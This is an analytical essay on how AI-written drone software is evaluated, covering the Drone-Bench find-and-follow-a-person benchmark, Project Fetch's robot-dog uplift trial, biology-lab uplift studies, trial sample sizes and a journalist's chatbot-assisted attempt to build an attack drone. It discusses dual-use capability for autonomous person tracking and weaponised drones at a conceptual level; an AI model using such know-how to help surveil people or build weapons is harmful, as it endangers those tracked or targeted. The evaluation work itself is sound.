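The extra realism may not seem worth this trouble. A program that only sends a few waypoints to an autopilot places little load on any computer, so a bench test would seldom change its score. A team that already has a drone and a suitable room may prefer to fly with a real camera. According to Jiang and colleagues, many commercial developers also rely mainly on real flights and skip simulation or HIL because they lack time, money or equipment.

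There is a stronger case for bench-testing software that has to process images quickly. Anthropic tested its models' vehicle-tracking programs in simulation with Betaflight, which normally runs on small flight controllers. The Russian team's work was therefore closer to real hardware than Anthropic's published tests. Running each model's best program on a drone-sized computer connected to a real flight controller would have been a fairly small addition. It would have shown whether the programs were fast enough to fly a drone, but not whether they could recognise a vehicle in real light.

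## The Drone-Bench tasks and the real indoor flight

Anthropic's vehicle test used simulated camera images, so it didn't show whether AI-written software could recognise anything in real light. For *Project Pilot* (2026), Anthropic and Andon Labs scored AI-written programs in simulation, then flew the best model's software on a real drone in an office. That software detected and followed a person better than the reference software did, but it couldn't guide the drone from one room to another.

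### Five sub-tasks in one office

The drone had to find a person in the office from a photograph of their face, then follow them. Andon Labs divided this into five sub-tasks and built a software version of each, so it could repeat the tests many times without setting up the drone. Together, these five tasks form the benchmark Drone-Bench.

| Sub-task | What the software receives | What it must do |
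|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Videos of the office | Build a 3D model and turn it into a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | The drone's current view, and office images taken from known positions | Work out where the drone is on the map |
| Navigate | The map and repeated position estimates | Plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
| Detect | The drone's video and a photograph of the person's face | Draw a box around that person in each image |
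| Follow | The boxes from Detect | Keep the person centred and at a steady distance |

Known algorithms exist for all five, but the models' programs had to work in real time.

The models wrote this software beforehand and did not steer the drone themselves. Andon Labs, replying to a reader's comment on its announcement of the benchmark, said the alternative was to have a model choose each movement, such as 3 metres forward or a 25-degree turn. It had found that this made the drone far too slow to follow anyone, and that the models chose badly.

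Speed remains a problem for newer models. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, briefly topped a robot-control benchmark but has to pause for seconds before each movement. In a three-second pause, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover over 4 metres, often enough to leave the room. A program Astra wrote in advance could respond to every camera image. A model's score at controlling a drone directly is therefore a poor guide to the flight software it can write.

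Anthropic describes how its model Claude Fable 5 tested its work before submitting it. In one run, the model estimated the tilt of the simulated drone's camera to within four degrees by finding the grout lines between floor tiles in a video and working out where they would meet in the distance. In another, it built a rough copy of what it expected the Follow environment to look like and used it to catch simple bugs. The copy differed from the real test environment but still reduced the number of submissions the model needed.

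A four-degree error can be harmless in one sub-task and serious in another. At 5 metres it shifts a point by about 35 centimetres, which would hardly matter for keeping a person in view but could put the edge of a doorway in the wrong place.

### What the baseline represents

A model passes a sub-task if it scores at least as well as the algorithm that Andon Labs' staff wrote for that sub-task with AI coding agents. The staff also combined their five algorithms and flew the whole task successfully.

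Anthropic describes the team as AI experts who are not full-time roboticists. The baseline is what this team achieved with the coding agents it had, rather than what people can do without AI or the best that people and AI could do together. It also depends on when the team did the work, because the same people would probably write better algorithms with newer agents.

Press reports can omit this detail. World Journal's *危險無人機？* ("Dangerous drones?"), a Chinese-language account of a report by the news site SFGATE, describes the comparison as human-written versus AI-written code. A headline that a model "beat a human" on Drone-Bench would mean that a model working alone had beaten people who used AI.

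World Journal also reports that Andon Labs wants to show what people with little programming experience can achieve with AI. That would be an uplift claim, but no such people took part in the tests.

A high score on the Follow sub-task may be weak evidence of uplift. MIT Technology Review's *Drones that dodge obstacles without guidance can pursue you like paparazzi* (2018) described the Skydio R1, a drone with 13 cameras that followed people by itself. It cost $2,499, and the buyer didn't have to write any software. The drone in Andon Labs' demonstration cost about $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. AI-written software may therefore make following a person much cheaper, but a buyer with $2,499 could already do it eight years earlier.

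Andon Labs ran the tests, and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, so it could not train its models on the tasks. This makes the scores more credible, which matters because an Anthropic model came first. But Anthropic advised on the benchmark's design, and the two companies had worked together before. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine that they set up in Anthropic's headquarters, and a shop where Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent in charge.

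Andon Labs also wants public attention for what AI can do, and World Journal mentions critics who doubt its motives. None of this is evidence that the scores are wrong. If a group with no connection to either company repeated the tests, the results would be better evidence of whether the scores are accurate than an argument about motives.

### Best of ten and the average

Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. This is better evidence of a trend than Holder's comparison of two Claude generations on his similarly named DroneBench. However, Andon Labs does not appear to have tested any of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

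Models did best at detecting and following, and worst at reconstructing the office and localizing the drone. By mid-2026, the highest scores were close to or above 100% of the baseline on four sub-tasks, but only about 47% on Reconstruct. The best model therefore scored about half as well on Reconstruct as Andon Labs' team did, which is different from getting 47% of the map right. Epoch AI's page *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes another Andon Labs test, in which models draw floor plans from photographs and a score of 1 means a perfect plan. A score of 100% on Drone-Bench means only that a model matched the team's score, and the team's own map may have contained errors.

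Fable 5 was the best of the 15 models. Anthropic reports that it reached the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten runs, but that its average score reached the baseline on only three.

A model can pass the best-of-ten test even if most of its runs fail. If each run independently has probability p of reaching the baseline, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

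| Chance of reaching the baseline in one run | Chance of reaching it at least once in ten |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

A model that fails four runs out of five will usually pass a test that counts only the best of ten runs. The average is the better measure if nobody checks the software before the drone takes off. The best run may be more relevant if a user can try ten programs in a simulator and keep the one that works.

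That user benefits only if the program itself caused the good result. If a model writes ten programs and one is excellent, the user can fly that one again. But if it writes one program that does well in one of ten simulated flights, that flight may have been lucky, and the user may have nothing to reuse. Anthropic calls the ten both runs and simulations, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the code and how much from the flights.

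According to Anthropic, the frontier of best runs was about six months ahead of the frontier of average runs. Fable 5's average performance in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single runs of models from the start of the year. Evaluators could treat a single pass on a sub-task as a warning that models might pass it consistently about half a year later.

The six-month lead depends partly on the choice of ten runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.51. If progress is also steady and the variation between runs stays the same, a six-month lead for the best of ten would become almost ten months for the best of 100. The lead also comes from one benchmark over a short period, so it may not hold for other tasks.

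### A wall mapped as a doorway

Fable 5's software then controlled the real drone. Anthropic says it detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline algorithms, and shows a video in which it stays closer to the person than the reference software does. This agrees with the simulation results, where these two sub-tasks had also gone well.

Navigation between rooms failed. The software had built an inaccurate map, which made its position estimates and planned path inaccurate too. In the video, the drone flies towards a wall where the map shows a doorway.

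Fable 5 failed in the office even though it had reached the baseline on Localize and Navigate in simulation. It seems unlikely that it could have reached the baseline using its own poor map, so the simulated tests of these sub-tasks probably supplied a better one or were easier in some other way. If they supplied a better map, the simulated scores measure how well the software navigates with a map supplied to it, whereas in the office it had to use the map it had made.

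The simulated Reconstruct score had already revealed the mapping problem before anyone flew the drone, and the real flight showed how that problem affected the other sub-tasks. The flight therefore did not necessarily expose the sim-to-real gap that one might expect.

Anthropic does not report the number of flights, the success rate or the tracking error for the real drone. In the video, Fable 5's program follows the person more closely than the baseline does, which is encouraging, but the sub-task also requires keeping a steady distance, and the person may not have walked exactly the same way for both programs. The evidence that Fable 5 beat the baseline in real flight is therefore weaker than the evidence from its ten simulated runs.

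### How five good components can fail together

Suppose that each of five components works in 90% of flights. If their failures are independent, all five will work in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59% of flights.

Every component looks good on its own, yet the drone fails in about four flights out of ten.

The components may not fail independently. In 100 flights, a component that scores 90% fails ten times. If all five fail in the same ten flights, perhaps because the office is dark, the drone completes the other 90. It completes only 50 if no two components ever fail in the same flight, because the failures are then spread over 50 flights. Five scores of 90% are therefore compatible with a success rate of anywhere from 50% to 90% for the whole task.

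Even this range assumes that a component works as well in the chain as it did in its own test. That assumption fails if the separate test provides better inputs than the chain does. For example, suppose a doorway leaves the drone 30 centimetres to spare on each side. The map misplaces the doorway slightly to one side, the position estimate is slightly wrong, and the steering drifts. Across flights, each error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. The drone gets through if the total error is below 30 centimetres in either direction.

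| Calculation | Success rate at the doorway |
|---|---|
| One error, with the other two at zero | 95% |
| Multiplying the three separate success rates | 87% |
| Adding three independent errors | 75% |
| Adding three errors that are always equal and in the same direction | 50% |

Multiplying the success rates from separate tests overestimates the overall success rate, even when the errors are independent, because errors small enough to pass each test can add up. Three errors of 12 centimetres, for example, can put the drone 36 centimetres off course. If the errors share a cause, they tend to point the same way, and the success rate falls further.

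Mapping errors are likely to affect both Localize and Navigate, because both rely on the map. If the map shows a doorway where there is a wall, better steering doesn't help, because the drone will still head for the wall.

Other errors matter less as the flight goes on. If Detect misses the person in one image, it may find them in the next, a fraction of a second later, and Follow can centre them again. This may partly explain why the last two sub-tasks worked well on the real drone. To predict the whole flight, an evaluator needs to know how long an error lasts and which later steps it affects, which five separate percentages do not show.

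### Does passing all five mean passing the whole task?

Anthropic argues that if a model reaches the baseline on every sub-task, we can infer that it can do the whole surveillance task at least as well as Andon Labs' team. It calls the five sub-tasks necessary and, together, "likely to be sufficient". In its view, Reconstruct was the only sub-task that models could not yet do, and success on the whole task would suddenly become feasible once a model could do it.

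Results on the separate parts are worth taking seriously because the team's own five algorithms completed the whole task when joined together, so components of that quality can be enough. Splitting up the task also gives earlier warning. A test that scored only complete flights would have given Fable 5 zero because of navigation between rooms, and hidden how close it was on the other parts.

But a model could match all five of the team's scores and still make different errors. The team could adjust its algorithms to each other until the drone flew properly, while the model's programs might not work together. For example, one might give distances in metres when the next expects map squares. Such a mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but it might not show up in any of the five scores.

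The list of sub-tasks may also be incomplete. Anthropic says that the drone has to find the person again if they move out of view, but the description of Follow covers only keeping them in view. If the person walks into another room, the software must stop following, choose where to search and return to navigation. None of the five descriptions includes that decision, so a model could pass every sub-task and the drone could still fail to find the person again.

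The sub-tasks may not all be necessary either. A reader who claimed no expertise replied to Andon Labs' announcement that a person looking for someone wouldn't map the whole building first, but would start walking, avoid obstacles and learn the layout on the way. Andon Labs answered that choosing each movement with a language model is too slow. This only partly addresses the objection, because ordinary software can also explore without a finished map. A model that wrote a good program of that kind could complete the whole task while failing Reconstruct.

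Fable 5's flight doesn't test Anthropic's inference, because the model had failed one sub-task and then failed the whole task. Giving Fable 5's software the team's map and leaving everything else unchanged would be a more direct test. If the drone then flew between the rooms and followed the person, the failure on Reconstruct was what had stopped it before. If it still got lost, there was another problem that didn't show up in the sub-task scores. Repeating the test while replacing one component at a time would show which components depend most on each other.

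### The GPT-6 Astra claim

In September 2026, a news aggregator reported that GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human baseline on all five sub-tasks in at least one attempt and had flown the office route. If the report is right, it supports Anthropic's prediction, because success on the whole task followed quickly once a model could do the mapping.

World Journal's account is more cautious. It reports scores above 90% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1, and says their code is almost as good as the human-written code. That would mean neither model beat the human baseline, so the two reports seem to conflict.

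Both statements could be true if one describes the best run and the other the average. For example, if Astra's ten runs on a sub-task ranged from 84% to 103% of the baseline and averaged 93%, its best run would have beaten the baseline and its average would have come close to it. This would fit the pattern Anthropic found with Fable 5.

An average score above 90% would not by itself show that Astra could map the office. If the best scores are 100% on four sub-tasks and 47% on the fifth, the mapping task Reconstruct, the average is already 89%, and raising the mapping score to 55% would bring it to 91%. Readers need the separate Reconstruct score to know whether Astra still has the earlier models' main weakness.

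Beating the baseline on all five sub-tasks "in at least one attempt" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the successes could come from different attempts. If a model independently has a 20% chance of beating the baseline on each sub-task in each run, then over ten runs it has a 57% chance of beating every baseline at least once, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of beating all five in any given run. Astra's real rates could be much higher, but we can't tell from this claim alone.

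The flight would be stronger evidence because every part has to work at once. World Journal describes a video that opens with an instruction to ChatGPT to find and follow a person. The drone then recognises the person and follows them from room to room, which Fable 5's software couldn't do. World Journal doesn't report how many real flights Andon Labs made or how many failed. One successful flight with no failures would put the lower bound on the success rate at only 5%, by the same calculation that gave 37% for Astu and colleagues' three flights. If Andon Labs chose the video from several attempts, even that bound would not apply.

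Viewers also need to know who wrote the software in each video. OODA Loop's summary of a press report from August 2026, before Astra's release, describes a drone gliding through doorways and around lamps. Andon Labs' reference software could do this, so a video of a drone changing rooms doesn't necessarily show that a model succeeded. The summary also describes the flight as "(mostly)" free of human control but doesn't explain what the person did.

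### One office, few people and slow flight

Anthropic lists several limits to the experiment. The drone flew slowly, Andon Labs used only one office floorplan and a small number of people, and nobody tested the software outdoors in a large crowd.

Ten runs in one office show how much results vary between runs, but not between offices. For example, Fable 5 estimated the camera tilt using straight grout lines in the floor, so it would need another method in a carpeted room. Glass walls or identical corridors might make mapping harder, while a single large room would make it almost unnecessary.

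The number of people present affects detection in particular. Suppose the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100 with the photograph, and each match is independent. The chance of at least one wrong match is about 5% with five other people in the office, and about 87% with 200 people in a crowd. A drone using this software could therefore seem reliable in Andon Labs' office but often follow the wrong person in a busy square.

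Slow flight gives the software time to correct its mistakes, so following a person who runs would be harder even in the same office. Anthropic still regards the results as a real signal of where model capabilities are heading, which seems fair given the improvement across 15 models. No one has tested how well a drone would follow someone through a different building or outside.

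## Project Fetch, a comparison of teams with and without AI on a real robot

Drone-Bench had no group working without AI, so its scores can't measure how much AI access helps people. Anthropic's Project Fetch had already compared teams with and without AI in August 2025, using a four-legged robot instead of a drone. It is a close precedent for a drone uplift trial because the participants had to connect to unfamiliar hardware, read its sensors and write software to move it. Its main weakness is that it compared only two teams.

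### Drone studies that come close

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to build drone software with or without AI. A few studies from 2025 have some of the features such a trial would need.

In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional drone or robotics experience watched recordings of flights and rated them. One group preferred an AI flight-planning system over conventional ground-control software in three categories of task. But the participants neither flew nor programmed anything, so their ratings aren't evidence that AI helped them achieve more.

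In *IGUANA* (2025), a study of how to control consumer drones, ten people did tasks with both a headset interface and an ordinary remote control. Half started with each, so that practice wouldn't favour either interface. This design would be hard to copy in a drone uplift trial, because someone who has just built a tracking program with AI already knows a solution before building one without it.

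*Hand by Hand* (2025) includes a group without AI. Some of its 36 participants, none of whom had flying experience, practised a flying task alone, while others had an AI-driven assistant that stimulated their muscles electrically. The groups differed significantly in how well they held their altitude, but not in speed control. The study concerns skill at the controls, whereas the drone evaluations in question concern writing software. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), researchers randomly split 58 students on a Swiss robotics course into two groups, but both groups used ChatGPT.

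### A day with two robot dogs

Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots, and randomly split them into two teams of four. One team worked with Claude, whose best version at the time was Opus 4.1, and the other worked with only the internet and their own knowledge. Each team had one day to make an off-the-shelf robot dog fetch a beach ball.

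The day had three stages. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a control program and use it to bring back the ball. Finally, they had to write software that would find and fetch the ball with nobody steering. The teams did not have to work out how the robot should move its legs, much as someone writing a find-and-follow program for a drone can leave the motors to the autopilot.

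The team with Claude completed 7 of the 8 tasks and the other team completed 6. Both teams connected to each of the two sensors, wrote a control program and found a way to track the robot's position. These four tasks took 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without. These totals are sums of the time spent on each task, and some tasks overlapped. Only the team with Claude got its robot to detect the ball. By evening that robot could walk up to the ball and push it around, but neither team's software could make the robot bring the ball back.

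Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method too early, and still had no connection at lunch. One of its members worked until near the end of the day to get usable lidar data.

Once it had a camera connection, the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. However, its control program showed the operator occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video. The team with Claude had nearly solved the tracking problem in the same time, but its plot had the coordinates flipped. It tried a different approach, which failed, and then went back to fix the mistake. It wrote about nine times as much code as the other team over the day, and Anthropic considers some of that code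 a distraction.

Many simulated tests start with the connection to the robot already working. A simulated Project Fetch that started this way would have left out the task on which Claude helped most, and might have found that AI slowed people down on the next two. Simulated uplift is also biased, for a separate reason, when the two groups' performance drops by different amounts in real flight. Leaving out the connection step could matter less for drones, because a well-documented autopilot is probably easier to connect to than this robot was.

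### A hint and a near-collision

The organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after it had struggled with the connection "for quite some time", and this changed the result. If the hint saved an hour (a hypothetical figure), the team would have needed 421 minutes without it, and the team with Claude would have been 2.3 times as fast instead of twice as fast. A future trial could set a rule beforehand, such as offering the same hint to anyone who has been stuck for 90 minutes, and record whether each person connected without it.

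The two teams also worked in the same room. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic attributes this to a human arithmetic error and says it hurt the other team's morale. One group should not be able to affect the other's performance in a controlled trial, so separate rooms would be better, especially with drones, which nobody can safely grab in flight.

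The hint probably made the measured uplift too small. The near-collision may have made it too large, and the choice of participants probably did too, at least as an estimate for ordinary beginners. All eight used Claude every day at work, so the control group had lost a familiar tool, and some of its members felt their coding skills had become less sharp. Anthropic expects a smaller gap between teams of people who are less familiar with AI.

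Even without these problems, the size of the uplift depends on the measure. With Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, U is 7/6, or about 1.2, for the number of completed tasks and 361/181, or 2.0, for speed on the four shared tasks. For fetching the ball autonomously, U is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Opus 4.7 works alone

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks by itself. It couldn't, and like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Anthropic therefore had rough versions of all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend (people alone, the model alone, and people with the model), and people with the model did best.

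In June 2026, Anthropic reported a second phase with a newer model, Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the initial instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on to the next task. The model's times are averages over three trials.

| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared tasks | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
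| The same four and detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | No | No | No |

Much of the model's code worked at the first attempt. The model used an outdated method for detecting the ball, but found a way to make it work. In the fetching task, the software could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't correct course well enough to bring the ball back. People using the handheld controller had learned to do this with some practice, and an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. Anthropic thinks current models could probably do the same with more time and supporting software.

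The second phase measures autonomous capability, not uplift, because no new participants took part in 2026. Dividing 361 minutes by 9 minutes 35 seconds gives 37.7, but this ratio compares people working without AI to a model working on its own. It is not a value of U because it includes no time for people working with Opus 4.7.

Estimating U from these numbers requires assuming that beginners would do as well with Opus 4.7 as the researcher who typed the instruction. If they did, they might finish the four tasks in about ten minutes, and AI would make them almost 38 times as fast. Anthropic argues along these lines that the uplift for non-experts is now even greater than in 2025, which is probably right for these tasks. But beginners might describe the job badly, interrupt a model that was on the right track, or spend half an hour checking the result. The researcher already knew what the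 robot had to do. Plugging in the laptop may also have solved part of the connection problem that had taken the human teams so much time.

The autonomy score is even less informative about fetching. Opus 4.7 failed on its own, but it might have succeeded with help from a beginner who watched the robot and described each mistake. Anthropic could have tested this by giving Opus 4.7 to a new team of volunteers.

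### Eight people, two results

Project Fetch had eight participants in two teams of four, but only one result per group, because each completion time belongs to a whole team. If the best programmer happened to be on the team with Claude, that person would have sped up the whole team, and nobody could tell this apart from the effect of AI.

Random assignment prevents the organisers from favouring one side, but with only two teams it can't balance out chance differences between them. If Claude made no difference, the team with Claude would still have been faster half the time, so a significance test on the team times can never give a p-value below 0.5.

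With a few more teams, the comparison could reach statistical significance. If AI made no difference and each group had four teams, all four teams with AI would beat all four without it in only 1 of the 70 possible ways to assign teams to groups. Counting the opposite result too, p = 2/70, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With three teams per group, the lowest possible p-value is 10%.

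Anthropic's eight volunteers could have reached the 3% figure if each had worked alone and everyone with Claude had beaten everyone without it. They would have needed eight robots or had to share robots in turns, and one person might have got much less done in a day than a team. Even then, a significant result would have shown only that AI helped, and the estimate of how much would have been very imprecise.

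Medical researchers have studied this problem in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as schools or clinics, to each treatment (Chaplin and Dwan, 2023, *Cluster‐randomized controlled trials*). According to the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, these trials have less power than trials that assign the same number of people individually, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. Anthropic assigned individuals and then put them into teams, but the statistical difficulty is similar.

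Researchers most often accept this loss to keep people in different groups from sharing what they learn, but *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends cluster randomization only when it is necessary. A drone trial could usually avoid it by having people work alone in separate rooms.

### How many builders a drone trial needs

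Suppose 30% of beginners without AI can build a program that makes a drone find and follow an object, and 60% can do so with AI. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates and p̄ their average. The number of builders needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference. With rates of 30% and 60%, n is about 42, so the trial needs 84 people who each work independently. The required number of people depends heavily on how much AI helps.

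| Success without AI | Success with AI | Builders per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 10 |
| 5% | 50% | 15 |
| 10% | 40% | 32 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |

These figures are rough for the smallest groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm. This raises the requirement from 42 to 69 people per group. Most existing uplift studies are far smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public evaluations on harmful tasks includes trials with 8 or 10 people per condition, and one with 15 teams split into groups of 4 to 6.

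Flying each person's drone many times reduces the number of people an evaluation needs by much less than it might seem, because repeated flights mostly test the same code. The review *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials* counts repeated measurements of one person as clustered data for the same reason.

Suppose ten builders make ten flights each, with a correlation of 0.5 between flights of the same build. If 30% of all flights succeed, a build that has just succeeded will succeed again 65% of the time, while one that has just failed will succeed on its next flight only 15% of the time. The correction used earlier for launches within a trial divides the 100 flights by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so they carry as much information as about 18 independent flights. With the same ten builders, even a million flights would carry no more information than 20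 independent ones.

The next table applies the same correction to the example with rates of 30% and 60%.

| Flights per builder | Builders per group | Flights per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |

A second flight for each build is probably worthwhile, since each group then needs ten fewer builders. Going from 10 flights per build to 100 reduces each group by only two more builders and requires almost 2,000 more flights per group. The best number of flights per build depends on what a flight costs compared with a participant.

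*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with an AI model completed the work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52 on a standard exact test). After a second attempt, four with the model and three without had completed the work. Experts helped people who were stuck, as Anthropic's organisers did with their hint.

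The Los Alamos researchers conclude that formal significance testing doesn't suit uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what happens at each step, which is good advice for a pilot study. The most useful finding of Project Fetch, that connecting to the robot was the main obstacle, came from watching people work. But an evaluator needs more than observation to show that AI doubles the success rate, and variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants.

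### The biology trial with 153 novices

A much larger trial of physical work took place in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Unlike Anthropic's organisers, the scorers did not know which group each participant was in.

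Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The difference was not significant, but the result does not rule out uplift.

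The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. If the real rate without AI was 6.6% and AI doubled it, then by the formula above, the study would have needed about 320 people per group.

This complicates another recommendation from Los Alamos, to choose a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such a task leaves plenty of room for uplift, but if almost nobody with AI can complete it either, the trial shows very little. Partly to avoid this, Anthropic chose a beach ball task that was meant to fill a day without being so hard that both teams made minimal progress.

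Partial results from the biology trial look better for AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, though this evidence is weaker than a planned test would have provided.

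Results were very different when models from the same period were tested on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts also answered. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

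Someone predicting the laboratory result from the computer-based one would have expected roughly a fourfold gain. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference between their results doesn't measure exactly how much of the gain is lost in laboratory work. But it is a good reason not to use a gain on digital tasks as an estimate of physical uplift.

The biology result is also becoming dated. Its participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. That should help, but advice accuracy is a digital measure,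 and only another laboratory trial could show how many more people would finish the work.

This problem may affect drone software less than laboratory work. Both groups in the biology trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. A person building a find-and-follow program does most of the work at a keyboard. In Project Fetch, written advice could solve even the main hardware difficulty, which was finding out which of several ways to connect would work. The uplift for drones could therefore be larger than in the biology laboratory, but a comparison of two teams with robot dogs is too small to show how large.

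## Outdoor flights by a novice and in army trials

The teams in Project Fetch worked indoors with robots that the manufacturer had already assembled. Someone who builds a drone and flies it outside also has to deal with weather and faulty wiring. The closest evidence about this comes from a journalist who spent 11 months building a drone with the help of chatbots, and from armies that tested commercial drones outdoors.

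### What the weather and the wiring add

Wind pushes a drone off course and drains its battery faster. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second through the air to a point 500 metres away and back. In still air the trip takes 100 seconds. With a steady headwind of 6 metres per second on the way out, its ground speed is 4 metres per second going and 16 returning, so the trip takes 156 seconds. A battery reserve that looked ample in a windless simulation might not be enough.

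Light changes during the day, so a program that finds an orange marker by its colour may work at noon and fail at sunset. Satellite positioning is often off by a few metres, and the error grows beside buildings that reflect the signals. An error of a few metres hardly matters over an open field, but it could put the drone on the wrong side of a hedge. Other transmitters can interrupt the radio link and freeze the operator's video.

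A simulator can include any of these problems, and Anthropic's had wind and GPS dropouts. Outdoors, though, they can combine in ways testers may not have planned for. A headwind might keep the drone in the air so long that it is low on power when the radio link fails.

A simulated drone also has no wires to connect and no propellers to damage. Real flights don't always require assembly either. For example, Astu and colleagues used a ready-made consumer drone for their three outdoor flights.

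### Smith's 11-month build

The journalist Matt Smith assembled his own drone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), he describes trying to build an autonomous attack drone with advice from four popular chatbots, to find out whether almost anyone could do it. Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026), which introduces the accompanying video, says he spent 11 months on the project with no engineering background and only chatbots to guide him. By his own account, however, Smith also consulted drone experts in Africa and South Asia and hired a local expert to interpret their advice.

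Hardware problems stalled the project. One kit never arrived, so after a month's wait Smith had to assemble the drone from separate parts. Wiring diagrams were missing or wrong, and the chatbots were bad at guessing that he had put one of a dozen wires in the wrong place. One of the human experts also made some mistakes.

The software went much faster, and in one day Smith got the drone's small onboard computer to recognise and track a type of moving object. He calls the tracking precise but gives no measurements, and he doesn't describe any flight in which the drone found or followed something. His result therefore concerns one component, and it is unclear whether that component would have worked in the air.

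On the first attempts to fly, the drone tipped over and scraped its propellers, and on one windy day it tumbled along the ground. Smith eventually flew it by radio control and landed it softly. In late July 2026, he let it fly a satellite-guided route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, traced the planned shape and came back to within a few feet of where it had started, but it hit the ground at high speed. Smith says the drone handled latitude and longitude correctly but not altitude. The flight would have passed a test that scored only horizontal position.

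A simulator might have revealed the altitude error without breaking anything, just as AeroEval's simulated flights revealed tower inspections at the wrong height. Smith doesn't identify the cause of the error. A simulated flight would have shown the same fast descent if the planned route contained the wrong heights, but if a sensor on the real drone was giving false readings, a simulated drone with a working sensor would have landed safely.

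A simulator would not have shown the misplaced wire, the missing kit or the damaged propellers. A test of the tracking software alone would have covered one day of an 11-month project, although the 11 months include waiting and don't measure Smith's working hours.

In Project Fetch, by contrast, written advice could solve the main hardware problem, probably because the robot dog was intact. A chatbot could not look up a misplaced wire on Smith's workbench and could find the fault only from what Smith told it or showed it.

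### One builder and no control group

Smith, who had no engineering training, got a home-built drone to fly a satellite-guided route with help from chatbots and hired experts. One such flight is enough to show that a beginner can do this with that help. But he did not show that a beginner can build a drone that finds and follows an object, because he never reported using the tracking software in flight.

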